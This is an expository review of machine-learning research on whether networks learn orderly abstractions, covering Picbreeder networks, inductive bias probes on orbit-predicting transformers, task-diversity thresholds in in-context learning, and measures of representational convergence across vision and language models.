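The evolved networks also had unusually few connections. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept this wiring, randomised the remaining weights and trained with gradient descent. Many of the resulting patterns were symmetric, though less orderly than the originals. They then started from fully connected networks and repeatedly removed units whose patterns nearly duplicated those of other units, retraining after each round. In one case this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343.

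They scored each network by the share of its weights that they could disturb, one at a time, while an image-reading AI model still recognised the object:

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved in Picbreeder | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Trained, near-duplicate units removed (best result) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Trained, reduced to the same size by standard methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |

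The score is crude, because a weight with almost no effect on the picture also passes. Still, it suggests that wiring matters and that gradient descent can find partly orderly solutions. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number varied by picture. The path could explain some of the large gap that remains.

### Other objections to the comparison

The networks' unusual mixture of activation functions does not seem to explain the result. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with ReLU alone and again found irregular patterns in all three pictures.

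Human selection is a more serious problem. Picbreeder users chose among randomly altered versions of pictures, which favored lineages that changed in appealing ways. People then judged the final networks by whether changes to their weights looked meaningful. The evolved networks had therefore been selected over generations for something close to the property being tested. These networks show that orderly solutions exist, but not that an open-ended search would find them without human taste guiding it.

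*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models made the choices. The researchers found the human collection more evocative and diverse, and people seemed to take larger steps from one published picture to the next. Human choices therefore seem to have affected which pictures Picbreeder produced, but differences between pictures do not show how orderly the networks behind them are. The rerun also did not fully remove human taste, because the AI models had learned from human pictures and text.

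Each network also had to draw only one picture. A network that drew thousands of skulls would save computation by working out symmetry once, which fits the argument that many tasks force networks to learn good representations. Kumar and colleagues accept that this might happen but leave the experiment to future work. When Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures, its units lacked the clear meanings found in single-picture networks, but three pictures are too few to test the idea.

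Nobody has shown that large language models are fractured in this sense, and the evidence from their behaviour is indirect. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues support the hypothesis, but *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) cites findings on both sides. Language models represent counting, colours and the days of the week along smooth, orderly curves, which suggests unified concepts. But GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning.

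### Training for regular representations

The main aim of Sheppard and colleagues was to get more orderly representations from gradient descent itself. They added a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses the main network's activity into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network is trained to reduce

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, the autoencoder has to squeeze each hidden unit's pattern across the whole picture into two numbers. Regular patterns survive this much better than irregular ones, so the penalty favours them. The activity is rescaled first, so the main network can't lower the penalty just by making its activity weaker. The autoencoder learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best, which keeps it from adapting to the irregular parts.

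In successful runs, networks trained with the penalty to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric units and clearer patterns than networks trained without it. But results varied with the random starting weights, and the penalised networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

A second experiment measured the effect on generalisation. Small transformers learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The transformers trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. In such tasks, a network often fits the training problems early but solves new ones only after much longer training, a delay known as grokking. The fastest version of the method applied the penalty to attention weights, which set how much a transformer draws on each position in its input. With weight decay,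 a standard technique that keeps weights small, this version reduced the median number of steps needed to solve 99% of new problems from 98,000 to 8,000. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 to 11,000, though two of the eight runs did not reach 99% within the limit.

These figures count training steps, and each step takes more computation when a second network is also being trained. Some of the gain comes from compression of any kind, so learned regularities account for only part of it. In another version of the method, an autoencoder that kept its random starting weights reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, and one that learned reduced it to 13,000.

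The results count against the idea that only an open-ended search can produce orderly representations. Sheppard and colleagues think the penalty works by pulling training off its direct path. But the penalty also changes which final solutions have the lowest total loss, so the experiments do not show that the change in path is responsible.

### The inductive bias probe

Most networks are too large for researchers to look at every unit as a picture. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called an inductive bias probe, which, unlike a linear probe, uses only a model's behaviour and not its internal activity. The reasoning is that a model that has learned the right abstraction should use it when generalising from a few examples of a new task.

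The test begins with a proposed world model, a rule that assigns each input to a state. Suppose that an agent starts at the first of five positions in a row and can move left, move right or stay. The inputs are sequences of moves and the state is the final position, so "right, right, left" and "right" both lead to position 2. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random labellings and calculate two quantities:

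respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They have to be read together, because a model that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on respecting state.

A transformer trained to predict the next move always chose a legal one, but scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board, a transformer's top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. This transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same architecture scored 0.71 and 0.84 without any training on the game.

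The models seem to have grouped together boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. This grouping is a sensible abstraction for predicting legal moves, but it leaves out much of the board.

### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variance. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

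In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. They compared the copies with a predictor that received the true state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

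The next test used force, which follows directly from the state. Newton's law of gravitation is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers gave the model the true forces at 1% of the points in the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in a much larger set of about 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed.

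They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that received the true state.

A search of this kind returns some formula even when the predictions follow no simple law. The five formulas are therefore better evidence that the model had no consistent law of force than that it had learned five strange ones. The comparison was also unequal, because the simple method received the planet's mass directly. The model could not have worked it out from the positions, since a planet's mass hardly affects its own path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing the force at two points in each test orbit, so that only distance varied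 within the orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses. The formula from that model was F ∝ m₁ / e^r, in which force correctly falls with distance, but far too quickly at long range.

The model could predict orbits without Newton's law because each planet follows an ellipse. Johannes Kepler discovered this decades before Newton explained it, and anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's timing along it can predict the next position without any notion of force. Accurate predictions therefore cannot show whether the model has learned an abstraction of shape or one of force. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) makes the related theoretical argument that models can agree on everything observed and still differ once someone changes part of the system.

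### What a defender of scale can answer

One reply is that the format of the data caused the failure. The orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe on the model's learned vectors recovered only 86% of the variance in the coordinates. Without accurate positions, the model could not compute accurate distances or forces. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the models learned to tolerate small errors.

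The result depended on how many past positions the transformer could use. With only two, it needs something close to

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network has to supply the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. Linear probes recovered 99.9% of the variance in the force from this network. From a network given 100 past positions, they recovered only about 90% of the variance in the force, but 99.8% of the variance in the measurements of the ellipse. This second network also predicted orbits more accurately.

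These experiments show that a transformer can learn an orderly representation of force, and that a network without one may have an orderly representation of something else. They give less support to the idea that scale leads to a representation of force. That representation was most precise when researchers who already knew Newtonian mechanics restricted the network to two positions, and better predictions accompanied a representation of the ellipse. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes, which don't show whether their networks would use force to generalise from a few examples.

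A defender can also point out that imperfect abstractions are still useful. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer to report which colour had more pieces on an Othello board, and earlier training on Othello raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%. Across the architectures they compared, models that did better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on such tasks.

Language models are trained on much broader data than the orbit model, including many explanations of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 the positions in five simulated orbits and the strength of the force at ten points in each, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. The test was small and newer models have replaced those three, but it shows that a model can be trained on many explanations of a law and still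 fail to recognise where it applies.

The defender's best argument depends on the variety of training data. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that language models may have nearly unified concepts for well-covered topics and fractured ones where data are sparse. Training the planetary model on more orbits of the same kind would not have helped, because an ellipse fits all of them. Three bodies of similar mass that attract one another strongly do not follow fixed ellipses, so representing force would help a network predict their motion.

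## How much varied data a general rule or a complex abstraction needs

All four views need an account of when a network memorises its training cases and when it learns a general rule. Vafidis and colleagues proved a minimum number of tasks for ideal classifiers, but a real network has to learn the rule through training, and it may first learn a different solution.

### Choosing among memorised tasks or solving any task

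In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The standard test uses linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of d numbers, w. Each example pairs an input x, also a list of d numbers, with an output

y = w · x + noise

The transformer sees several input-output pairs from one task and must predict the output for the next input. Before training, the researchers fix a pool of tasks. Every training prompt uses one task from the pool, with fresh inputs and noise. Task diversity is the number of tasks in the pool.

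One possible strategy is to memorise the whole pool. The predictor gives each stored task the weight exp(−E / 2σ²), where E is the sum of the task's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the noise variance, and answers with the weighted average. This is the best strategy for tasks from the pool. Another is ridge regression, which ignores the pool and fits w to the examples while shrinking it slightly towards zero. This is the best strategy when a task could be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve.

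Suppose each task is a single number, the pool contains only 1 and 4, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt gives one example, x = 1 and y = 4. The memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on task 4 and estimates 4, while ridge regression estimates 4 / 1.25, or 3.2. Memorising therefore needs fewer examples when the task is familiar. If the true task is instead 2, which is not in the pool, then after four examples with x = 1 and y = 2 the memorising predictor settles on 1, the closer of its two options, and further examples move its estimate even closer to 1. Ridge regression estimates 1.88 after four examples and 1.97 after sixteen.

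### The threshold found in 2023

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023) trained transformers on regression tasks with eight dimensions and up to 16 examples per prompt. With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like a predictor that memorises the training tasks, and did badly on new ones. With larger pools, they moved towards ridge regression and eventually matched it on new tasks.

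The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by adding prompts without adding tasks. More prompts per task made the transformer behave more like the memorising predictor below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. Training for longer had the same effect as using larger batches, since both supply more fresh prompts. More data from the same tasks can therefore help or hinder a network in learning a general rule, depending on how varied those tasks are.

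A transformer above the threshold did not minimise its training loss, because the memorising predictor would have had a lower loss on the pool. The data alone cannot explain this, so some inductive bias in the network or its training must have favoured the general solution. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or widening them raised it. Widening the larger transformer did not change its threshold.

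The threshold was roughly 2^14 tasks at 8 dimensions, 2^15 at 16 and 2^16 at 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension in each case. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks evenly, which rises exponentially with the dimension.

### When the tasks span the space

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, set out to explain this transition with a model simple enough to solve exactly. They removed everything from the transformer except a single attention layer without its usual normalisation. Apart from one small term, its prediction is

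prediction = next input · Γ · (average of y × x over the examples)

The average is already a rough estimate of w, up to scale, so training only has to find the matrix Γ that corrects it. In the high-dimensional limit, the transition occurs when the number of tasks equals their dimension.

This happens because six tasks in eight dimensions span at most a six-dimensional subspace. Training does not push Γ to preserve anything outside that subspace, so the model discards it as noise. On average, a new task drawn at random has a quarter of its squared length outside the subspace, and the model misses that part. Eight random tasks span the whole space. The multitask theorem similarly requires the tasks' boundaries to span the latent factors.

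Eight tasks is far fewer than 16,384. The simplified model has only about d² parameters, so it cannot store a list of thousands of tasks even if doing so would lower its loss. The theory therefore gives the point at which training covers all directions, but a full transformer may have room to keep memorising well beyond it. The theory also requires the number of training prompts to grow with the square of the dimension, so doubling the dimension requires four times as many. Adding prompts doesn't always help, because the error on new tasks can fall, rise and then fall again.

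The number of training tasks can also be a misleading measure of diversity, because a thousand similar tasks may span only a few directions. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* that a model of this type can solve any task within the span of its training tasks, including combinations absent from training, but not tasks outside it. If half the training tasks lie along one axis and half along another, the model can solve a diagonal task between them, but not one along a third axis. Diversity also sped up learning. When groups of tasks shared some directions, the model learned the shared part first and the rest quickly afterwards.

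Adding training tasks does not always improve performance. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, varied how strongly the training tasks used each direction. Adding training tasks steadily reduced the error when the test tasks used the same directions to the same extent, but could increase it when the test tasks lay along directions that were weak in training.

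### Two thresholds with different causes

Regression experiments do not show what happens inside a network at the transition. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this using Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. A two-layer transformer received a sequence from one chain and had to predict the next state.

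The general solution used an induction head, two attention layers that work together. In the sequence A B C A B D A, the first layer records, at each state, which state came before it. The second layer finds the states that followed earlier As, here B both times, and predicts B. This works for any chain. The memorising solution averaged information about neighbouring states into a single vector that identified the chain, then used stored probabilities for that chain. When the researchers copied this vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the transformer predicted as if the second sequence came from the first chain. Memorising therefore also involved an abstraction, a variable for "which chain" that many different sequences share.

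The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, depends on which circuit forms first. Memorising takes longer with more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of their number. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing down the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised the threshold tenfold. Neither changed the number of chains the network needed to tell apart.

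The researchers trained 64 transformers on the same 94 chains, each from a different random starting point. Some formed the induction head early, and others had still not formed it after 50,000 steps. Because the networks had the same design and training chains, chance early in training decided which abstraction each one learned. This is unusually direct evidence that the path of training matters, although it applies only near the threshold.

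The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, appears to reflect limited capacity. Between the thresholds, the transformer learns the general solution and later replaces it with the memorised one, which has a lower training loss. The general solution lasts for a time roughly proportional to 1 / (7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it lasts about four times as long with 6,000 chains as with 5,000. Above 7,000 chains it should last indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from finite training runs, and a second method, based on the share of chains that the network had memorised, put the threshold at about 5,000.

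On this account, longer training is harmless above the upper threshold, but between the two thresholds it eventually makes the network lose the general rule. Enlarging the network can have the same effect because it leaves room to memorise more. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the threshold grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector that identifies the chain, up to a limit. Removing one layer from the part that reads the vector lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

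### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) derived how much data each solution needs. Their documents come from a fixed set of topics, where a topic is simply a list of word probabilities, and word order does not matter. The general solution counts the words seen so far in a document. Its estimate for a word is

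(times the word has appeared + 1) / (words so far + vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of four words, a word that has appeared three times among the first six gets a probability of 4/10. This rule works for any topic. The specialised solution instead stores the word probabilities of each training topic, infers which topic the document belongs to, and uses that topic's probabilities.

The counting rule is nearly the same for every word, and the amount of data needed to learn it does not depend on how many topics there are. The specialised solution requires an estimate of every word's probability in every topic. Its average excess loss, compared with already knowing the topics, is about

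topics × vocabulary size / (2 × training words)

It therefore emerges once the number of training words exceeds the number of topics times the vocabulary size. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, the threshold is 16,384 training words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. With enough topics, the general solution appears first, lasts over a range of data that widens in proportion to the number of topics, and is then replaced. One-layer transformers matched both predictions without any fitted parameters.

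Adding documents from the same topics will therefore eventually replace the general rule with the specialised solution, unless something prevents it, such as a limit on the model's size or training. If new topics arrive at the same rate as new documents, the ratio stays the same. Cagnetta and Christensen object to calling the specialised solution "memorising", because it stores topics rather than documents, and each topic covers an unlimited number of new documents. In the terms used here, both solutions involve abstractions, but only those of the general rule still apply to new topics.

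The result seems to conflict with the regression experiments, where more data made a transformer above the threshold more general. Those transformers trained on 128 million prompts. With a pool of 32,768 tasks, that is about 3,900 prompts for each task's list of eight numbers. If the same statistical argument applies, this was far more data than they needed to specialise. Limited capacity is a plausible reason why they did not. It would explain why enlarging the small transformer raised its threshold, but it fits less well with the finding that widening the larger one had no effect. The specialised solution may also have been hard to find by gradient descent.

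### Rules that are not straight lines

Regression tasks all have the same simple form, so they show the effect of variety but not of complexity. In a slightly more complex task, the output is a curve applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two ways to build a one-layer attention model for such tasks. One converts the inputs into a fixed set of curved features before attention. The other applies attention to the original inputs and then learns a curve for the result.

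With d inputs, the fixed-feature model needs a prompt of about d^k examples to recover a component of degree k. The other model needs only about d examples, whatever the degree, as long as the curve has some straight-line component. For 20 inputs and a cubic component, the fixed-feature model needs roughly 8,000 examples and the other needs roughly 20. Both models face the same tasks, so the data an abstraction needs depends on the network's design as well as on the abstraction. This supports the view that built-in structure matters, although the fixed-feature model could do better on familiar tasks when the pool was small.

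### Parts made of parts

Many real concepts have several levels. A face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, each made of smaller shapes, and each can vary in appearance and still be the same kind of part. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which turns this structure into a task with exact rules.

Each class has several versions, and each version is a short string of parts. Each part also has several versions, made of smaller parts, and so on down to the symbols that the network receives. The rules for which strings can stand for which parts are random, except that no string can stand for two different parts. Suppose one version of a class is AB, where A can be written as xy or zx, and B as zz or yx. The input may then be xyzz, xyyx, zxzz or zxyx. A network that gives xy and zx the same internal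 value has formed an abstraction of A. If it also gives zz and yx the same value, it can treat the four strings as one.

The researchers found that a network with enough layers needs about this many training examples:

examples needed = classes × versions^levels

With 10 classes and 8 versions, this gives 10 × 8² = 640 examples for two levels and 10 × 8³ = 5,120 for three. Each further level multiplies the requirement by eight. When every part splits into two smaller ones, the number of possible inputs grows far faster:

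| Levels | Symbols per input | Possible inputs | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5,120 | 640 |
| 3 | 8 | about 21 million | 5,120 |
| 4 | 16 | about 350 trillion | 40,960 |

The formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. Because the rules are random, a pair such as xy happens to be more common in some classes than in others. Any other way of writing A has exactly the same pattern across classes, so the network can discover that the two are interchangeable from how often each occurs with each class. The typical size of these differences, relative to the average, is

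signal = √(versions × symbols / versions^levels)

where "symbols" is the number of different symbols available at each level. With a limited number of examples, chance also makes the counts vary:

noise = √(classes × versions × symbols / examples)

With ten symbols and three levels, the signal is √(80/512), or about 0.40. The noise is about 1.12 at 640 examples, much larger than the signal, and falls to 0.40 at 5,120 examples. Setting the expressions for signal and noise equal gives the formula, and the number of symbols cancels out.

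The experiments matched the formula closely. Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one more layer than the task had levels, which learned it at the predicted number of examples. At the same point, swapping one version of a part for another stopped affecting the networks' internal activity. This connects generalisation with a specific abstraction more directly than accuracy alone could. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial share of all possible inputs, as did networks with enough layers but trained in a way that left their internal features almost unchanged.

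The networks also needed the statistical clues. When the rules made every pair equally common in every class, even networks with enough layers usually stayed close to chance after training on over 90% of all possible inputs. Deciding whether a sum is odd is the simplest case of this problem, and it was the hard feature in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. The number of levels therefore determines how much data an abstraction needs only if its parts give some hint of the whole.

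The researchers checked the formula on real data from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 versions, they estimated that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to the number modern networks need in practice. This is only weak support for the formula, because the range is wide and they did not measure the number of levels or versions.

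### From the hierarchy model to language

Linguists describe sentences with similar rules. In a context-free grammar, abstract symbols such as "noun phrase" expand into other symbols until only words remain. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) treats the random hierarchy model as a simplified context-free grammar and uses it to compare transformers with convolutional networks.

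Unlike language, the original model gives every part the same length and a fixed position. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) removes this restriction. A part can expand into strings of different lengths, so a learner also has to work out where each part begins and ends. The data needed still grows only as a power of the number of rules and the size of the vocabulary, a prediction confirmed by experiments with convolutional networks and transformers.

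A network trained on data generated by a hierarchy may not learn that hierarchy. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) cites findings that when a hierarchical rule and a non-hierarchical rule fit the training data equally well, neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learn the hierarchical one. Which rule a network learns then depends on inductive bias.

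The most direct test on real language comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. It uses the same comparison of signal and noise but needs no artificial grammar. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The noise in a training set of P tokens is about 1/√P. A model can use context at distance n only if the link is stronger than the noise, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/2β). Longer context in turn reduces the uncertainty about the next token, and the avoidable part of that uncertainty shrinks as n^(−γ). Putting the two together gives

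avoidable loss ∝ P^(−γ/2β)

The measured value of γ was about 0.33 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and about 0.27 for a set of Wikipedia articles. If β were 1, doubling the useful context would take four times as much text. That doubling would remove about 20% of the avoidable loss on TinyStories.

The predicted rates closely matched the learning curves of transformers trained from scratch on both collections. The prediction depends partly on the networks, because the researchers had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models. However, three types of transformer gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is mainly a property of the text. The theory assumes that a model quickly learns whatever structure lies within its useful context. It predicts how the loss falls but does not identify the abstractions responsible.

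### What carries over to large models

The exactly solvable models are far simpler than any language model. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) calculate the whole course of training for one attention layer. With long prompts, the perfect general solution is a multiple of the identity matrix, which only rescales its input. A result about how fast training finds such a matrix may not hold for a network with hundreds of layers and competing circuits.

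The mechanisms are more likely than the numbers to carry over to large language models. Researchers first identified induction heads in such models, and Gibson and colleagues note that other work has found vectors in them that represent the task in the prompt. Nobody had yet traced a full circuit for this second mechanism in a large model. Kwon and colleagues also cite evidence that in-context learning generally succeeds only on kinds of language data that training covered, which gives some support to the idea that the span of training tasks matters for language too.

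The thresholds depend on the network and the type of task. They range from eight tasks for a linear model in eight dimensions to tens of thousands for a full transformer on the same type of problem. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks. Without such a division, nobody can tell whether a language model is above or below a threshold.

Suppose a model trains on ten trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000. By the rule for the topic model, it would have enough data to specialise in up to roughly 100 million separate topics. If text were a mixture of fewer topics than that, a large enough model could eventually stop using its general rule. But real topics overlap, new ones keep appearing, and word order carries much of the meaning, so the number of independent things to learn could be far larger or far smaller than any count of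 topics.

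## Whether models with different training share the same abstractions

Two networks can both learn a general rule and still use different internal variables to apply it. To check for this, researchers give both networks the same items and use a measure of representational similarity to score how closely their internal arrangements of those items match. They can't compare units one by one, because a unit in one network has no particular counterpart in the other, and the networks may have different numbers of units. Much of the dispute about convergence concerns which measure to use and what counts as a high score.

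### Distances and neighbours

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure, meaning that it takes every pair of items into account. For each network, researchers subtract the average position of all the items, then take the dot product of every pair of positions. This gives a table of how similar the items are in that network. CKA is 1 if the two networks' tables are the same up to scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating all the positions, or enlarging them all by the same factor, does not change the score.

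A neighbourhood measure depends only on which items are close together. To compute one such measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, researchers list the k items nearest to each item in each of two networks. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists, averaged over all items.

Suppose that two networks each have a single unit, and that four pictures have these values:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry |
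|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Second network | 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

In both networks, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the lorry, so the neighbourhood score with k = 1 is a perfect 1. But the cat and the lorry are 7 apart in the first network and 3 apart in the second, while the dog and the car are 3 apart in the first and 7 in the second.

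CKA reflects this disagreement. Subtracting the average of 3.5 gives −3.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 3.5 for the first network, and −1.5, −3.5, 3.5 and 1.5 for the second. Multiplying the two values for each picture and adding the results gives 21, and the squares of each network's values add up to 29. With a single unit, CKA is

21² / (29 × 29) ≈ 0.52

Both networks separate animals from vehicles, so in one sense they share an abstraction, although neither measure identifies it. The networks arrange the items within each group differently.

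### The original evidence from pictures and captions

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. The models that did well on more visual tasks had more neighbours in common. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, using ten neighbours, and kept the best score.

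Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. This means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The score was well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance (10/1,023) but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that short captions caused part of the gap.

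Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of input. They argued that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how similarly a model represents two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### Calibration against shuffled pairs

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues identified two ways larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. One is by having wider layers. When a layer has many units and there are few items, even two sets of random positions have a CKA well above zero, and this baseline grows with the number of units per item. Huh and colleagues' comparisons had between 0.19 and 8 units per item. In contrast, the chance score for neighbours depends only on k and the number of items.

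The other is the number of layers. Comparing two 12-layer models involves 144 pairs of layers, while comparing a 32-layer model with a 40-layer one involves 1,280. The best of 1,280 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles give a threshold that only about 5% of chance results exceed. The calibrated score is

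(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose that a large model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a small one scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.22, so the small model turns out to be the better match.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which items were nearby, but not on how far away those items were. The researchers named this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

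Shuffling can show whether two models' arrangements are related but not why, because any common cause, such as a similar design, would make real pairs score higher than shuffled ones.

### The same comparison with millions of items

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the surviving agreement was local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection. In such a small collection, a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles as neighbours, so two models can agree because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, a vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make of car.

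The researchers kept the original 1,024 items as queries and added more items that could be their neighbours. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. A larger collection also makes the test harder, because many items are almost equally close and small errors can change their order. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the difficulty of the test explains only part of the drop.

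Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, to 150,000 out of 15 million, and the score between vision and language models remained stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail.

They also checked whether stronger language models continued to move closer to vision models. Among 55 language models, those that beat the original study's strongest model on at least one test did not follow the study's trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The original trend line predicted these models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than their average agreement did. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. The researchers did not scale up both kinds of model together, so a vision model's limits could have held down the agreement scores.

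Longer descriptions did not close the gap between vision and language models either. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. By then, agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% on a measure that ranks all the distances between items. On the ranking measure, agreement was higher within single categories, at 77% to 85%, which fits poorly with the idea that the models disagree mainly about fine detail within categories.

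### Relations, distances and linear structure

CKA is global and uses distances, while the nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores them, so comparing the two changes two things at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences with a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, the study joined all the items into a tree with the shortest total length, then calculated the share of links that two models' trees had in common.

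In the example with four pictures, both networks' trees link cat to dog and car to lorry. The third link is dog to car in the first network's tree and cat to lorry in the second's. Two of the three links are the same, so the score is 0.67, even though the distance between the cat and the lorry more than doubles from one network to the other.

After calibration, agreement on these links generally rose with the models' ability, as agreement on neighbours did. Models therefore share some large-scale structure as well as neighbourhoods. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened at both scales. But this requirement quickly becomes strict as the tolerance narrows. A link whose length differs by 10% keeps 91% of its weight in the most tolerant setting but less than 0.01% in the middle one. The results show that models don't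 match closely on distance, but they don't show that the distances are unrelated.

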